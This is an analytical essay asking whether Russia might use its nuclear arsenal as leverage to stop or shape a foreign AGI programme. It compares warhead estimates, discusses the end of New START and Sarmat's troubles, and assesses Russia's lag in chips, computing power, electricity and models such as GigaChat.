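# Would Russia Use Its Nuclear Arsenal as Leverage over AGI?

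## Nuclear leverage, AGI and the Russian arsenal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Companies in the United States and China are the closest to building it, and many strategists expect the state that builds it first to gain a large military and economic advantage. Nuclear leverage is the use of a stated or implied threat of nuclear attack to change what another state does. Some analysts think Russia cannot build AGI itself and might use its nuclear arsenal as leverage to stop, slow or shape another country's attempt.

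The suspicion that Russia would use its nuclear arsenal as leverage over AGI has an obvious basis. Russia can destroy the United States, and the Pentagon regards Russia's nuclear arsenal as the world's largest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. But Russia lacks the chips, computing power and large enough companies to build a leading AI system. President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. If he meant that and expected Russia to finish well behind, he would have a reason to interfere, and nuclear weapons are the one field in which Russia still matches the United States.

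No Russian official appears to have publicly threatened nuclear use over a foreign AI programme. The expectation that Russia would use its arsenal as leverage over AGI is an inference from its capability and motive.

### Four concepts

Deterrence is the use of threats to keep another state from taking an action it has not yet taken. Since the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Putin has repeatedly invoked Russia's nuclear weapons, apparently to keep Western forces from intervening. A state that yields to such a threat only has to continue not acting, and it can deny that the threat influenced its decision.

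Compellence is a threat meant to make another state stop or reverse something it is already doing. In October 1962, for example, President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles it was installing in Cuba, and he put a naval blockade around the island. Both sides have to do more than in deterrence, because the threatening state has to name an action and usually a deadline, and the threatened state has to give way where others can see it. Since American companies are already working towards AGI, a Russian demand that they stop would be compellence, even if Moscow described it as defensive.

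Preventive war is war begun to stop a future shift in power. Israel acted on this logic in 1981, when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a single air raid to keep Iraq from acquiring a nuclear weapon. Pre-emption, by contrast, responds to an attack that the striking state believes is imminent. A Russian attack on an unfinished AGI programme would normally be preventive, since no attack on Russia would be imminent.

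Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks provide most of it, because an attacker cannot easily find them. Russia also has a missile regiment at Yurya whose rockets probably carry transmitters in place of warheads, as a backup way to send launch codes. Because Russia and the United States both have second-strike capability, a Russian nuclear attack on the United States would very likely lead to Russia's own destruction, which gives others reason to suspect that any threat of one is a bluff. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russian officials already worry that American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons could leave their nuclear forces unable to survive an attack. An AI system good enough to track submarines or mobile launchers would make that worry worse.

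### What nuclear leverage over AGI could mean

People who predict Russian nuclear threats over AGI can mean quite different things, and evidence for one prediction is often not evidence for another.

In the most dramatic version, Moscow would openly demand that Washington stop training a particular model or shut a particular data centre, and would threaten to use nuclear weapons if it refused. This is the purest form of compellence. Russia would risk its own destruction, and it would also need a way to verify that the United States had complied, when a training run is much easier to move or conceal than a missile site in Cuba. If Russia had made such a demand, the record would probably contain it.

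Russia would be demanding much less if it declared a limit only on particular military uses of AI. It might announce, for example, that it would treat an AI-directed attack on its nuclear command system as the start of a nuclear war. American companies could still build whatever they liked. This deterrent threat would be much more credible than a threat over a commercial product, because everyone already believes Russia would fight to protect its nuclear command system.

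Russia could also use an implied threat to win access to AI technology or a seat in negotiations. Russian diplomats could make the threat without mentioning an attack, by saying that a settlement on advanced AI that ignored a power of Russia's size would not be stable. Arms control shows how warheads can secure a seat in negotiations. President Trump has sought three-way nuclear talks with China and Russia (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*, 2026), and Russia's place in such talks follows from the size of its arsenal. It is much less clear whether that standing would carry over into talks about AI. This form of leverage is also the hardest to detect, because it would look the same as an ordinary diplomatic request.

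In the last version, Russia would hack, sabotage or even bomb an AI data centre or its power supply, then draw attention to its nuclear forces so that the victim hesitated to hit back. Part of this is already in American military planning. General Gregory Guillot, who heads US Northern Command, testified in 2026 that Russia could hit critical infrastructure in the United States with conventional missiles and other non-nuclear means, hoping to wear down political will and end a conflict on its own terms. He was not speaking about AI, but large data centres would be natural targets for such strikes. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the theory that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, also starts with this sort of non-nuclear action.

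### The arsenal in numbers

The standard public estimate of Russia's forces is the Nuclear Notebook, which staff of the Federation of American Scientists publish in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Its 2026 edition on Russia, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), puts the country's military stockpile at about 4,400 warheads as of March. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the American stockpile at about 3,700. Kristensen and Korda (2026) also compare the two arsenals in *World nuclear forces*, their chapter in the yearbook of SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute. Strategic weapons can reach another great power's homeland, while non-strategic weapons have shorter ranges and are meant for a regional war. "Deployed" means mounted on missiles or kept at bomber bases.

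| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed on land-based missiles | 892 | 400 |
| Deployed on submarine missiles | 704 | 970 |
| At bomber bases | 200 | 300 |
| All deployed strategic warheads | 1,796 | 1,670 |
| Strategic warheads in storage | 810 | about 1,830 |
| Non-strategic warheads | 1,794 | about 200 |
| Military stockpile | 4,400 | 3,700 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,020 | 1,342 |
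| Total inventory | 5,420 | 5,042 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 324 | 400 |
| Missile submarines (missiles) | 13 (208) | 14 (280) |
| Nuclear-capable heavy bombers | 60 | 65 |

Calling Russia's arsenal the world's largest is a little misleading for the AGI question, because its lead comes entirely from non-strategic weapons. The strategic weapons are the ones that could reach a data centre in Texas or Virginia. The United States has about 3,500 strategic warheads to Russia's 2,606, counting those in storage, and the two countries are close to parity in those ready for use.

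The non-strategic weapons matter more to Russia's neighbours. Kristensen and Korda assign 767 of them to the navy, 488 to the air force, 232 to the army and 307 to air, coastal and missile defence. Many of the defensive weapons would be of little use for threatening computing facilities. Russia has refused American proposals to limit its non-strategic weapons, arguing that they offset NATO's superior conventional forces.

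Russia keeps its strategic missiles, in silos and on submarines, on alert and able to launch within minutes, but it appears to keep its non-strategic warheads in storage depots, apart from their launchers. Putin said in December 2024 that non-strategic forces should stay on constant alert, but Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that Russia normally mates the warheads with their launchers. A Russian leader who wanted to send a nuclear message without using a weapon could therefore move some warheads out of storage and expect foreign intelligence services to notice.

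### Why the counts differ

Other counts of the same forces are lower or higher, mostly because they count differently. In *Current status*, the analyst Pavel Podvig, who runs an independent project on Russia's strategic forces, gives 575 deployed launchers and about 1,530 warheads for January 2026, roughly 270 fewer warheads than the Notebook gives.

Bombers account for about half of the gap. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces until February 2026, each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Podvig's total adds up only under this rule: 930 warheads on land-based missiles, 544 on submarines, and one for each of 57 bombers. (One line of his summary gives 47 bombers, evidently by mistake, since he lists 15 Tu-160s and 42 Tu-95s.) The Notebook counts the roughly 200 weapons stored at bomber bases, because crews could load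 them quickly.

The rest of the gap reflects real disagreement about what Russia has. The Notebook counts 160 more warheads on submarines than Podvig does and 38 fewer on land. The land totals are close, but the Notebook includes 40 old SS-18 heavy missiles and Podvig lists none. His land total is still higher because he counts more of the newer Yars missiles, and his numbers imply nearly four warheads on each, compared with three in the Notebook.

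In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, gave Congress a third figure of approximately 4,600 Russian warheads, with 2,600 for strategic forces and up to 2,000 for theatre use. It was the first time in more than thirty years that the US government had disclosed its estimate of the Russian total. Kristensen and colleagues took "up to 2,000" as a ceiling and raised their own estimate of non-strategic warheads from 1,477 the year before to 1,794. Most of the apparent growth of the Russian stockpile between the 2025 and 2026 editions therefore reflects a revised estimate rather than new warheads.

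The agreement among these sources is also weaker support than it looks, because the SIPRI figures come from two of the Notebook's authors and the Notebook's non-strategic figure now relies on Strategic Command's. Kristensen and colleagues warn of an echo chamber in which governments and researchers cite one another, and note that the US military tends to prefer worst-case numbers. They have little confidence in their non-strategic estimate. The strategic figures are more reliable because for years researchers could check them against treaty data.

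### The end of New START

Those data have now stopped. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers in total. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. By the time Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the two countries had completed 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed strategic warheads.

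In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. On 5 February 2026, the day it expired, Trump wrote that the two countries should instead negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Six days later Russian officials said that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. The two countries also reportedly had an informal understanding, which Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described as a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Counted from February, that period ended in August. On 20 October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the lack of a treaty "extremely dangerous" and pressed for urgent talks, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. He added that Moscow had to take the British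 and French arsenals into account.

For the first time since 1972, no agreement limits how many strategic weapons the two countries may deploy. In *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists shortly before the expiry, Knox (2026) warned that the two could field hundreds of additional weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. The Notebook repeats a 2023 calculation that Russia could increase its deployed forces by up to 60 per cent. On its 2026 figures, loading all 810 strategic warheads now in storage would add 45 per cent. Crews could arm bombers in hours or days, but fully loading the submarines could take months, and changing the warheads on every land-based missile could take several years.

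Russia does not seem to have started loading extra warheads on a large scale. The State Department judged that Russia probably exceeded the warhead limit towards the end of 2025, but it had high confidence that there was no large-scale activity above the limit. Extra warheads would add little to Russia's ability to destroy the United States. The loss of inspections and data may matter more to nuclear leverage. If Russia began loading warheads during a dispute over AI, American officials would have less information to judge whether they were seeing a threat, a long-planned change or a misread satellite image.

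### A troubled modernisation

Russia has spent decades replacing its Soviet-era nuclear weapons and says the work is about 90 per cent complete for its land-based missile force, the same figure it gave in 2023. The Sarmat, a heavy silo-based missile meant to replace the SS-18, has had the worst problems. It was due in 2018. It flew successfully in April 2022, probably failed in February 2023, and in September 2024 suffered a failure that badly damaged its test silo at Plesetsk, in northern Russia. Another failed test in 2025 damaged launch facilities again. On 12 May 2026 Russia announced a successful test, the missile's second known success.

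Deployment may nonetheless have begun. In November 2026 the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, published satellite images of crews loading a missile into a silo at the Uzhur base in Siberia in June. It concluded that Sarmat "may have begun to enter service". Defence24's *Satellite images leave no doubt. Russia is deploying Sarmat missiles* quotes that conclusion, though its headline is much more confident. The institute also suggested that Russia might have carried out a third successful test in the autumn, but UNN's *Russia may have secretly tested the "Sarmat" nuclear missile* cites other analysts who found no trace of a launch in the images. Russia plans to put the missile on combat duty by the end of the year, although only two tests are confirmed to have succeeded and at least two have failed. *Russia moves troubled Sarmat nuclear missile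 toward deployment despite repeated test failures* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that the institute still considers the missile's reliability an open question.

Official Russian statements are a poor guide to progress in modernizing the arsenal. In December 2025 the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, announced that crews had loaded the last Yars missile into its silo in the Kaluga region. Satellite images from March 2026 showed that construction had not started at two silos in the missile field there. Eight of twelve planned Borei-class submarines are in service, and each has taken about eight years to build.

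Russia's bombers are in the worst shape. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones and destroyed seven Tu-95s, leaving roughly 45. Russia has since moved most of these to Ukrainka, in the Far East, and scattered its Tu-160s. Replacements are arriving slowly. The air force expected four modernised Tu-160s in 2025 but had received only two by early January 2026, after delays so long that Russia's industry ministry had taken the manufacturer to court. The next bomber, the PAK DA, was supposed to begin state flight tests in February 2026, but in March the factory was still assembling the first prototype for ground tests.

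These problems probably do little to weaken Russia's nuclear leverage for now. Bomber weapons make up only about a ninth of its deployed strategic warheads. Sarmat's delays matter more, because the SS-18s it is meant to replace entered service in 1988 and can carry up to 400 warheads, over a third of what the land-based force could hold. If they wear out before Sarmat works, that force will shrink. But Russia has about 1,596 warheads deployed on missiles, nearly all of them at least six times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Even if half failed to arrive, a far worse record than anyone has demonstrated, about 800 would still reach their targets. The United States' new Sentinel missile is also at least four years late and about 81 per cent over budget. Russia also continues to produce new weapons, including the Oreshnik intermediate-range missile and the nuclear-powered cruise missile and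 torpedo that it tested in 2025.

### Means and intent

On any of these counts, Russia has the means for all four forms of leverage. The difference between Podvig's 1,530 and the Notebook's 1,796 would not change how a government answers a Russian threat. The United States has the same means against Russia, so the numbers cannot explain why Russia in particular would make threats over AGI.

Russia's nuclear forces and its intentions have also been poor guides to each other recently. In 2020 US Strategic Command predicted that Russia's stockpile would grow significantly over the decade, mainly in non-strategic weapons. In March 2026 the State Department still saw no indication of a large-scale increase. Russia's deployed strategic forces in 2026 were close to their September 2022 level, though Russian officials had repeatedly issued nuclear warnings over Ukraine in between. An observer counting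 warheads would have learned almost nothing about when or why those warnings came.

Very few people would make the decision. Only Putin, the defence minister, Andrey Belousov, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, are thought to hold the briefcases that can authorise a nuclear launch, and an order from Putin needs the signature of one of the other two. Satellite images cannot show what these three men think of an American AGI programme. Kristensen and colleagues think Putin may find it useful to stay ambiguous about when he would use nuclear weapons.

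## How far Russia is behind in chips, computing power and models

Russia's motive for interfering with another country's AGI programme depends partly on how far behind it is and whether it could catch up on its own. It is much further behind in chips than in models. Russian companies release language models that do roughly what foreign models did a year or two earlier, but they train them on foreign chips, and Russia has little prospect of making comparable chips this decade.

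### Chips

A process node is a generation of chip-making technology, named in nanometres (billionths of a metre). The number once measured a chip's smallest features and is now closer to a brand name, but a lower number still means more transistors fit into the same area and each calculation uses less electricity. Training a large AI model takes a huge number of calculations, so a country that can only make older chips would need far more of them, and far more power, to do the same work.

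According to Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, leading AI chips are now at 3 nanometres, while Russia's industrial roadmap aims for 28 nanometres by 2030. Foreign manufacturers reached 28 nanometres in 2011, so Russia would be about nineteen years late even if it met its target. Mikron, the country's largest chipmaker, has worked mainly at 90 nanometres and above. These chips are good enough for bank cards and a lot of military electronics, but not for training a competitive language model.

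Russian firms used to get round this weakness by designing processors at home and paying TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to produce them. TSMC made the Baikal-M processor at 28 nanometres and the newest Elbrus at 16. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Taiwan joined the Western export controls and TSMC stopped supplying the designers of both chips, which no Russian plant could make. This probably did limited direct damage to Russian AI, because Elbrus and Baikal are general-purpose processors for office computers and servers. The greater harm is that a Russian company with a good design for an AI chip now has no one to manufacture it. A single foundry in Taiwan supplies almost all of the computing power behind notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

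Restricted Western chips still reach Russia. In December 2025 the manufacturer Delta Computers introduced the Delta Sprut XL, which it marketed as the country's most powerful AI platform. It runs on Intel processors and holds up to 20 NVIDIA H200 accelerators. Export controls ban the sale of both to Russia. The company's founder, Andrey Chernyshev, had conceded earlier that year that "for now, we are on foreign chips". He presented the engineering as the Russian contribution, since the Sprut fits more accelerators onto a board than Western servers usually do. Selectel, a Russian cloud company, openly lists the H200 and the older H100 among the chips its customers can rent.

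There seems to be no reliable public count of these chips, but there are signs that the numbers are small. *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) cites a survey in which the most widely used graphics chip among Russian companies was NVIDIA's A4000, a workstation card with about a ninth of the H200's memory. Sokolov, a Ukrainian military analyst, concludes that Russia cannot scale up its supply of smuggled hardware. That seems right for frontier models, where a single project needs hundreds of thousands of chips. But a few thousand are enough to run existing models for government and business, or to train a moderately large one.

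### Computing power

The research institute Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of connected AI chips) and China had 15 per cent. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), based on Epoch and Federal Reserve data, shows the same two figures, less than 5 per cent for the European Union and 5 per cent for everyone else. Russia shares that last 5 per cent with Japan, Britain, India, South Korea and the Gulf states, so its share is unlikely to be much above 1 per cent.

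These percentages are uncertain because the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of global cluster performance, according to Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*. Epoch, which has since retired the dataset, thought the overall distribution was still broadly representative. But Russian companies that have bought smuggled chips have a reason not to disclose them, so the data may understate Russia's share. Even if Russia had three times as much computing power as the data suggest, it would still be far behind China.

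The gap between the largest clusters is even wider. In 2021 Yandex, the company behind Russia's main search engine, put a machine called Chervonenkis on the TOP500 list of supercomputers. It had about 1,600 NVIDIA A100 chips and was the most powerful Russian machine on the list. Epoch lists 550,000 chips, of a much newer generation, as planned for the second phase of xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. The comparison is a little unfair, since it sets an American plan against a Russian machine from before the invasion. Russian companies may have built larger clusters since then without publicising them, but a cluster would have to be hundreds of times larger than Chervonenkis to match Colossus 2.

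Ownership of AI computing power is also becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's data on chip purchases. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that, among the models Epoch considers notable, the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated computing power used for frontier training.

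A more favourable measure for Russia is the number of cloud clusters with AI chips that national providers operate. In *Kirill Chernovol* (2026), published by the Gaidar Institute, an economic research institute in Moscow, Chernovol said that Russia was level with Singapore and Japan on this measure and could claim to be a "secondary AI power". But the measure ignores the size of clusters, so one with a hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. Chernovol also thought that the United States and China had formed a duopoly and would most likely keep it.

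### Electricity

Data-centre power capacity is a rougher measure, but it covers whole countries. Russia has about 1.8 gigawatts, against 50.4 in the United States, 30.9 in China and 3 in Germany, according to a Moscow Times report relayed by the Serbian outlet Kurir in *PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC!*. The United States has about 28 times as much as Russia, and China about 17 times. The figures include data centres that host websites and bank records, so they measure AI computing power only indirectly. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 alone would need about 1.56 gigawatts, nearly as much as the capacity of all of Russia's data centres combined.

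Other totals for Russian data-centre capacity differ widely because they count different facilities. *В России стремительно растут мощности ЦОД* (2026), from the technology site iXBT, gives 5.38 gigawatts for September 2026, but that includes cryptocurrency mines, and most mining machines cannot train AI models. Commercial data centres alone had 991 megawatts at the end of 2025.

An industry association expects this commercial capacity to grow by 10 to 12 per cent in 2026, down from 18 per cent in 2025 and 22 per cent in 2024. At the 2026 rate, it would take at least six years to double. The size of the largest AI data centre, almost always an American one, has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

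Russia has plenty of gas, coal and uranium, but its data centres are short of grid connections. About 80 per cent of them are in Moscow and St Petersburg, where the networks are close to their limits, and the Moscow region was expected to add only 66 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026 instead of the planned 199. In a survey of 1,200 people in the industry, 64 per cent had faced electricity shortages in the past year when building or expanding data centres, and about a third had postponed a launch, according to Kommersant's *Почти две трети участников рынка ЦОД в России столкнулись с нехваткой мощностей*. Russian officials still often present energy as the country's great advantage in AI. Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's envoy for investment, wrote in November 2026 that Russia had the cheapest and most abundant energy for AI and declared the bottleneck solved, as quoted in Defence24's *Russia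 aims to become an AI superpower*.

The war has made this worse. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex data centres that accounted for roughly 11 per cent of Russia's capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The companies restored most services, but full repairs could take six months, and Yandex permanently lost about 3 per cent of the affected cloud customers' data. Putin has since approved a programme to build data centres in the coal regions of Kuzbass and Yakutia, where old mines could shelter them, according to UNIAN's *Війна в Україні фактично "ховає" великі амбіції Росії у сфері ШІ*. Russia's nuclear arsenal did not deter Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, from bombing Russian AI infrastructure. The strikes also showed Moscow how vulnerable data centres are to cheap conventional weapons.

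### Money and people

Russia's AI software market was worth 25 billion roubles, or about $318 million, in 2025, bne IntelliNews reports. Epoch put the hardware cost of one planned Microsoft and OpenAI site in Atlanta at $13 billion. Software sales and hardware budgets aren't directly comparable, but the Russian figure gives an idea of how little revenue Russian companies have to reinvest. Stepan Gershuni, a Russian technology investor, told the *New York Times* that a serious attempt to build a rival model would cost several billion or even tens of billions of dollars, and that Russian business did not have the money.

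The state could in principle pay, as it did for the nuclear arsenal, but Putin seems wary of doing so. At Sber's AI Journey conference in November 2026, he said the most advanced models kept getting more expensive and would require huge new investment, and he warned of the risks to banks lending to such projects, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026).

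Many of the people who might have built a Russian frontier model have left. Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, had gone abroad that year. The best-known example is Arkady Volozh, who founded Yandex and now runs Nebius, a Dutch company with a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Nebius plans a site in New Jersey that Epoch lists at 300 megawatts, almost a third of the capacity of all commercial data centres in Russia.

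In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) traces Russia's weakness to causes older than sanctions and the recent emigration: insecure property rights, courts that are not independent and a lack of political competition. He also notes that research spending has hardly changed as a share of GDP since 2010. Kiselev argues that regimes that concentrate power in a small circle are bound to stagnate technologically. China fits this claim poorly, since its political power is also highly concentrated and it is second in the world in AI. He makes a narrower point more convincingly, that foreign companies will not trust a Russian data centre with their data when Russian state agencies could demand access to it. Even without sanctions, then, Russia could not easily finance large clusters by renting them out.

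### GigaChat and Alice AI

Sber, a state-owned bank that has become Russia's main AI developer, released GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026. According to a company press release in Business Standard, *Sber Unveils Next Generation of GigaChat 4* (2026), the model can plan a task, use outside software, check its own results and work for several hours without help. It can take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, or more than 2,000 pages. Sber published the flagship as open source under the permissive MIT licence, along with the weights of a compact version that has 37 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and needs only one or two graphics cards. The press release does not give the flagship's size. GigaChat 3 Ultra, published a year earlier, had 702 billion parameters, and Sber described it as trained from scratch.

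A developer that trains a model from scratch starts with random parameters, and most of the cost comes from having the model learn from trillions of words. It is cheaper to download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and continue training it on Russian text. The result may be just as useful to a customer, but the developer who adapts it gets much less practice in the expensive part of the work and must rely on whoever trained the original for the next big improvement.

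Yandex, whose current assistant is Alice AI, appears to have taken the cheaper route of starting from foreign weights, at least in part. In July 2026 Kremlin spokesman Peskov discussed Russian models at a youth forum, and NSN's *Песков* reported that Yandex had not built its platform from scratch and had taken its "first pebble" from abroad. That fits a model that began with foreign weights, but it is unclear from the remark which weights Yandex used or how much of Alice AI still depends on them.

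Evidence on the quality of Russian models comes mostly from their developers. On Sber's own tests, GigaChat 4 scored 86 points in Russian dialogue, 87 on general tasks and 85 in programming, iXBT reported in *Миллион токенов и часы автономной работы* (2026). Sber placed it among the leading open models, alongside China's DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM and France's Mistral. That comparison leaves out the strongest American models, whose developers do not publish their weights. Sber's head, German Gref, claimed only that GigaChat was approaching leading Chinese models such as DeepSeek, according to Glavcom's *Війна проти України руйнує амбіції Путіна у сфері штучного інтелекту*.

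Independent test results for Russian models are scarce. Two weeks before GigaChat 4 came out, no Russian model appeared in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers on the same tasks. That absence doesn't show that Russian models would score poorly. Now that Sber has published the flagship, outsiders can test Sber's claims about it. Until they do, nobody has a good basis for saying how many points separate GigaChat from the best American or Chinese model.

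Release dates are a cruder measure of the lag. In September 2026 Sber introduced GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning, which works through a problem before answering, and called it the only Russian open model with that ability, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» выпустил первую в России открытую модель ИИ с режимом рассуждений* (2026). OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek had published an open one in January 2025. On this one feature, Russia's open models were two years behind the United States and 20 months behind China. Sber could also study DeepSeek's published method, which is much faster than inventing one.

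### Official estimates and rankings

Peskov said at the July forum that Russia remained among the five countries taking part in the AI race, but that GigaChat and Yandex's models could not compete with the leading American ones. He hoped to narrow the gap through "inhuman efforts". Russian outlets ran conflicting headlines about his remarks, with News.ru reporting that Russia was one of the leaders in AI and NSN reporting that it had dropped out of the leaders' race.

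The two parts of Peskov's statement are compatible. Few countries have companies that train their own large language models, and Russia may well be in the top five by some count of these. But fifth place means little when the top two countries have about 90 per cent of the measured computing power.

Other Russian estimates of the lag range from months to years. Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of Putin's administration, told a Russia–Africa media forum that Russia was a leader alongside the United States and China, with models perhaps 6 to 12 months behind. Sokolov reports that in December 2025 specialists at the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a state university in Moscow, put the lag in generative AI at three to five years. The HSE estimate is more credible because it was unflattering to the government that the university advises, while Oreshkin had a strong incentive to make Russian technology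 sound attractive.

Even so, three to five years looks too high an estimate of the lag in the models themselves. No publicly available model in November 2023 could do what Sber says GigaChat 4 does now, so if the company's description is roughly accurate, Russia is less than three years behind in those capabilities. It is more than five years behind in the ability to build such systems without foreign chips or published foreign research, so a single number can't describe both gaps.

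Tortoise Media's Global AI Index for 2024 ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries for AI implementation, innovation and investment. Russia is also outside the top ten in Stanford's AI Vibrancy ranking and in a United Nations assessment of countries' readiness to use AI. These rankings are evidence that Russia is not a general leader in AI, because they combine many indicators and place it well below countries it regards as lesser powers.

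These rankings don't show how far apart countries are. Russia could rank 31st with half the leader's computing power or with a hundredth of it. An index of the whole economy is also a poor measure of a single well-funded military project, or of smuggled hardware. Russia's V2U reconnaissance drone, for example, uses a small NVIDIA module to navigate without satellite signals. The Global AI Index is two years old, which is a long time in this field.

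### The law on "sovereign" and "national" models

On 26 July 2026 Putin signed Russia's first general law on AI. It creates two legal categories, "sovereign" and "national" models, and applies to large foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build other products. News.ru reports a threshold of 1 billion parameters. Models that small can run on a phone, and even the compact version of GigaChat 4 is 37 times that size. The threshold therefore covers nearly every modern language model and can't be used to tell which ones are advanced.

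In practice, the law affects the domestic market. According to Mail.ru, the president approves the national AI strategy, while the government decides what support developers receive and can name cases in which only Russian AI is allowed. How officials treat foreign components will matter a great deal to Yandex. If they require models to be trained from scratch, a model that began with foreign weights would not qualify for the most protected uses. But if they accept any model that a Russian company has adapted and runs in Russia, the country could soon have many "national" models built on Chinese ones.

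bne IntelliNews called the law an inadvertent admission that Russia had next to nothing in the way of sovereign AI to regulate. That is too harsh, given that Sber trains large models itself. But the law does suggest that the government expects Russian models to lose some of their customers in open competition. It fits Putin's wish for models that no foreigner can switch off. Its known provisions deal with AI inside Russia and offer no support for the idea that Moscow plans to restrict AI development elsewhere.

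### What open-weight models change

Russian businesses already use foreign models on a large scale. Yandex's models processed only 54 per cent of tokens on its platform for business customers in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), which cites figures Yandex gave to Kommersant. Alibaba's Qwen processed 21.2 per cent, DeepSeek 13.5 per cent and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 7.5 per cent. On the cloud platform of MTS, a telecommunications company, customers used Chinese models 11 times as much in those six months as in the whole of 2025. Customers like Chinese models because they are cheap and because sanctions make Western services hard to pay for.

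A Russian company that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own machines and adapt it to Russian documents, and the developer cannot turn it off. The gap between what a Russian bank and a German bank can do with AI may therefore be quite small. But published weights do not narrow the gap in developing models, because they do not include the training data or the experience of running a cluster of 100,000 chips, and they cannot replace the chips. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, Russian users would keep the old ones and fall behind again. Mint's *Russia's AI ambitions marred by Ukraine war, labour shortage, western sanctions* reports some unease in Russia about relying on Chinese technology.

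This access could weaken Russia's motive to stop others. A country that gets capable AI for free a few months after its rivals loses much less from their progress than a country that is shut out. Trying to halt frontier development would also put Russia's own supply at risk, since the open models it uses come out of the same competition. And a nuclear threat that stopped only American companies would give China the lead, and Beijing might not keep sharing its models.

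Open weights would help Russia much less with AGI than they do with today's commercial models. A developer that believed it had built AGI might well refuse to publish the weights, or its government might forbid it to. Even if Russia got the weights, it would have little hardware to run them on. If an AGI system can do the work of a researcher or an engineer, the number of copies a country can run matters as much as having the system, and the United States could run far more of them. So open weights give Russia good reason to tolerate foreign AI for now, but they would not protect it from the sudden shift in power that could tempt it to make nuclear threats.

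Russia also has little time to change its position. Gref told Russian senators that AGI might appear around 2030, Lenta.ru reports. Russia hopes to master 28-nanometre chips by the same year. If both forecasts are right, Russia will be learning to make the chips of 2011 when another country completes AGI. A successful threat could probably delay AGI by a year or two at most, which would not be long enough for Russia to catch up.

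## What Russian officials have said about Western AI

Russia's weakness in AI gives it a reason to interfere with foreign programmes only if its leaders see those programmes as a danger they cannot deal with in other ways. In public, they mostly say that the danger is dependence on foreign AI and that Russia should build its own. President Putin, former president Dmitry Medvedev and Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov have criticised Western AI, but in their main statements on the subject, none demanded that another country stop developing AGI or threatened it for continuing.

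### Putin from 2017 to 2025

On 1 September 2017 Putin told schoolchildren at an open lesson in Yaroslavl that AI was the future of all humankind and that whoever led in it would rule the world. In remarks that people quote much less often, he also said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that if Russia took the lead it would share its knowledge with the whole world, as it did with nuclear technology (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*).

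Putin warned against a monopoly on AI and proposed sharing the technology. He compared this to sharing nuclear technology, which is less generous than it sounds because Russia sells power reactors abroad but keeps its warhead designs to itself. He also predicted that countries would fight future wars with drones and that the side with the better drones would win.

Of all Putin's statements, his 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world gives the most support to the idea that Russia would interfere with a foreign AGI programme. But he was speaking to pupils at the start of the school year, five years before ChatGPT, when Russian companies could still buy Western chips. He was probably trying to interest the pupils in science more than to set out a strategy.

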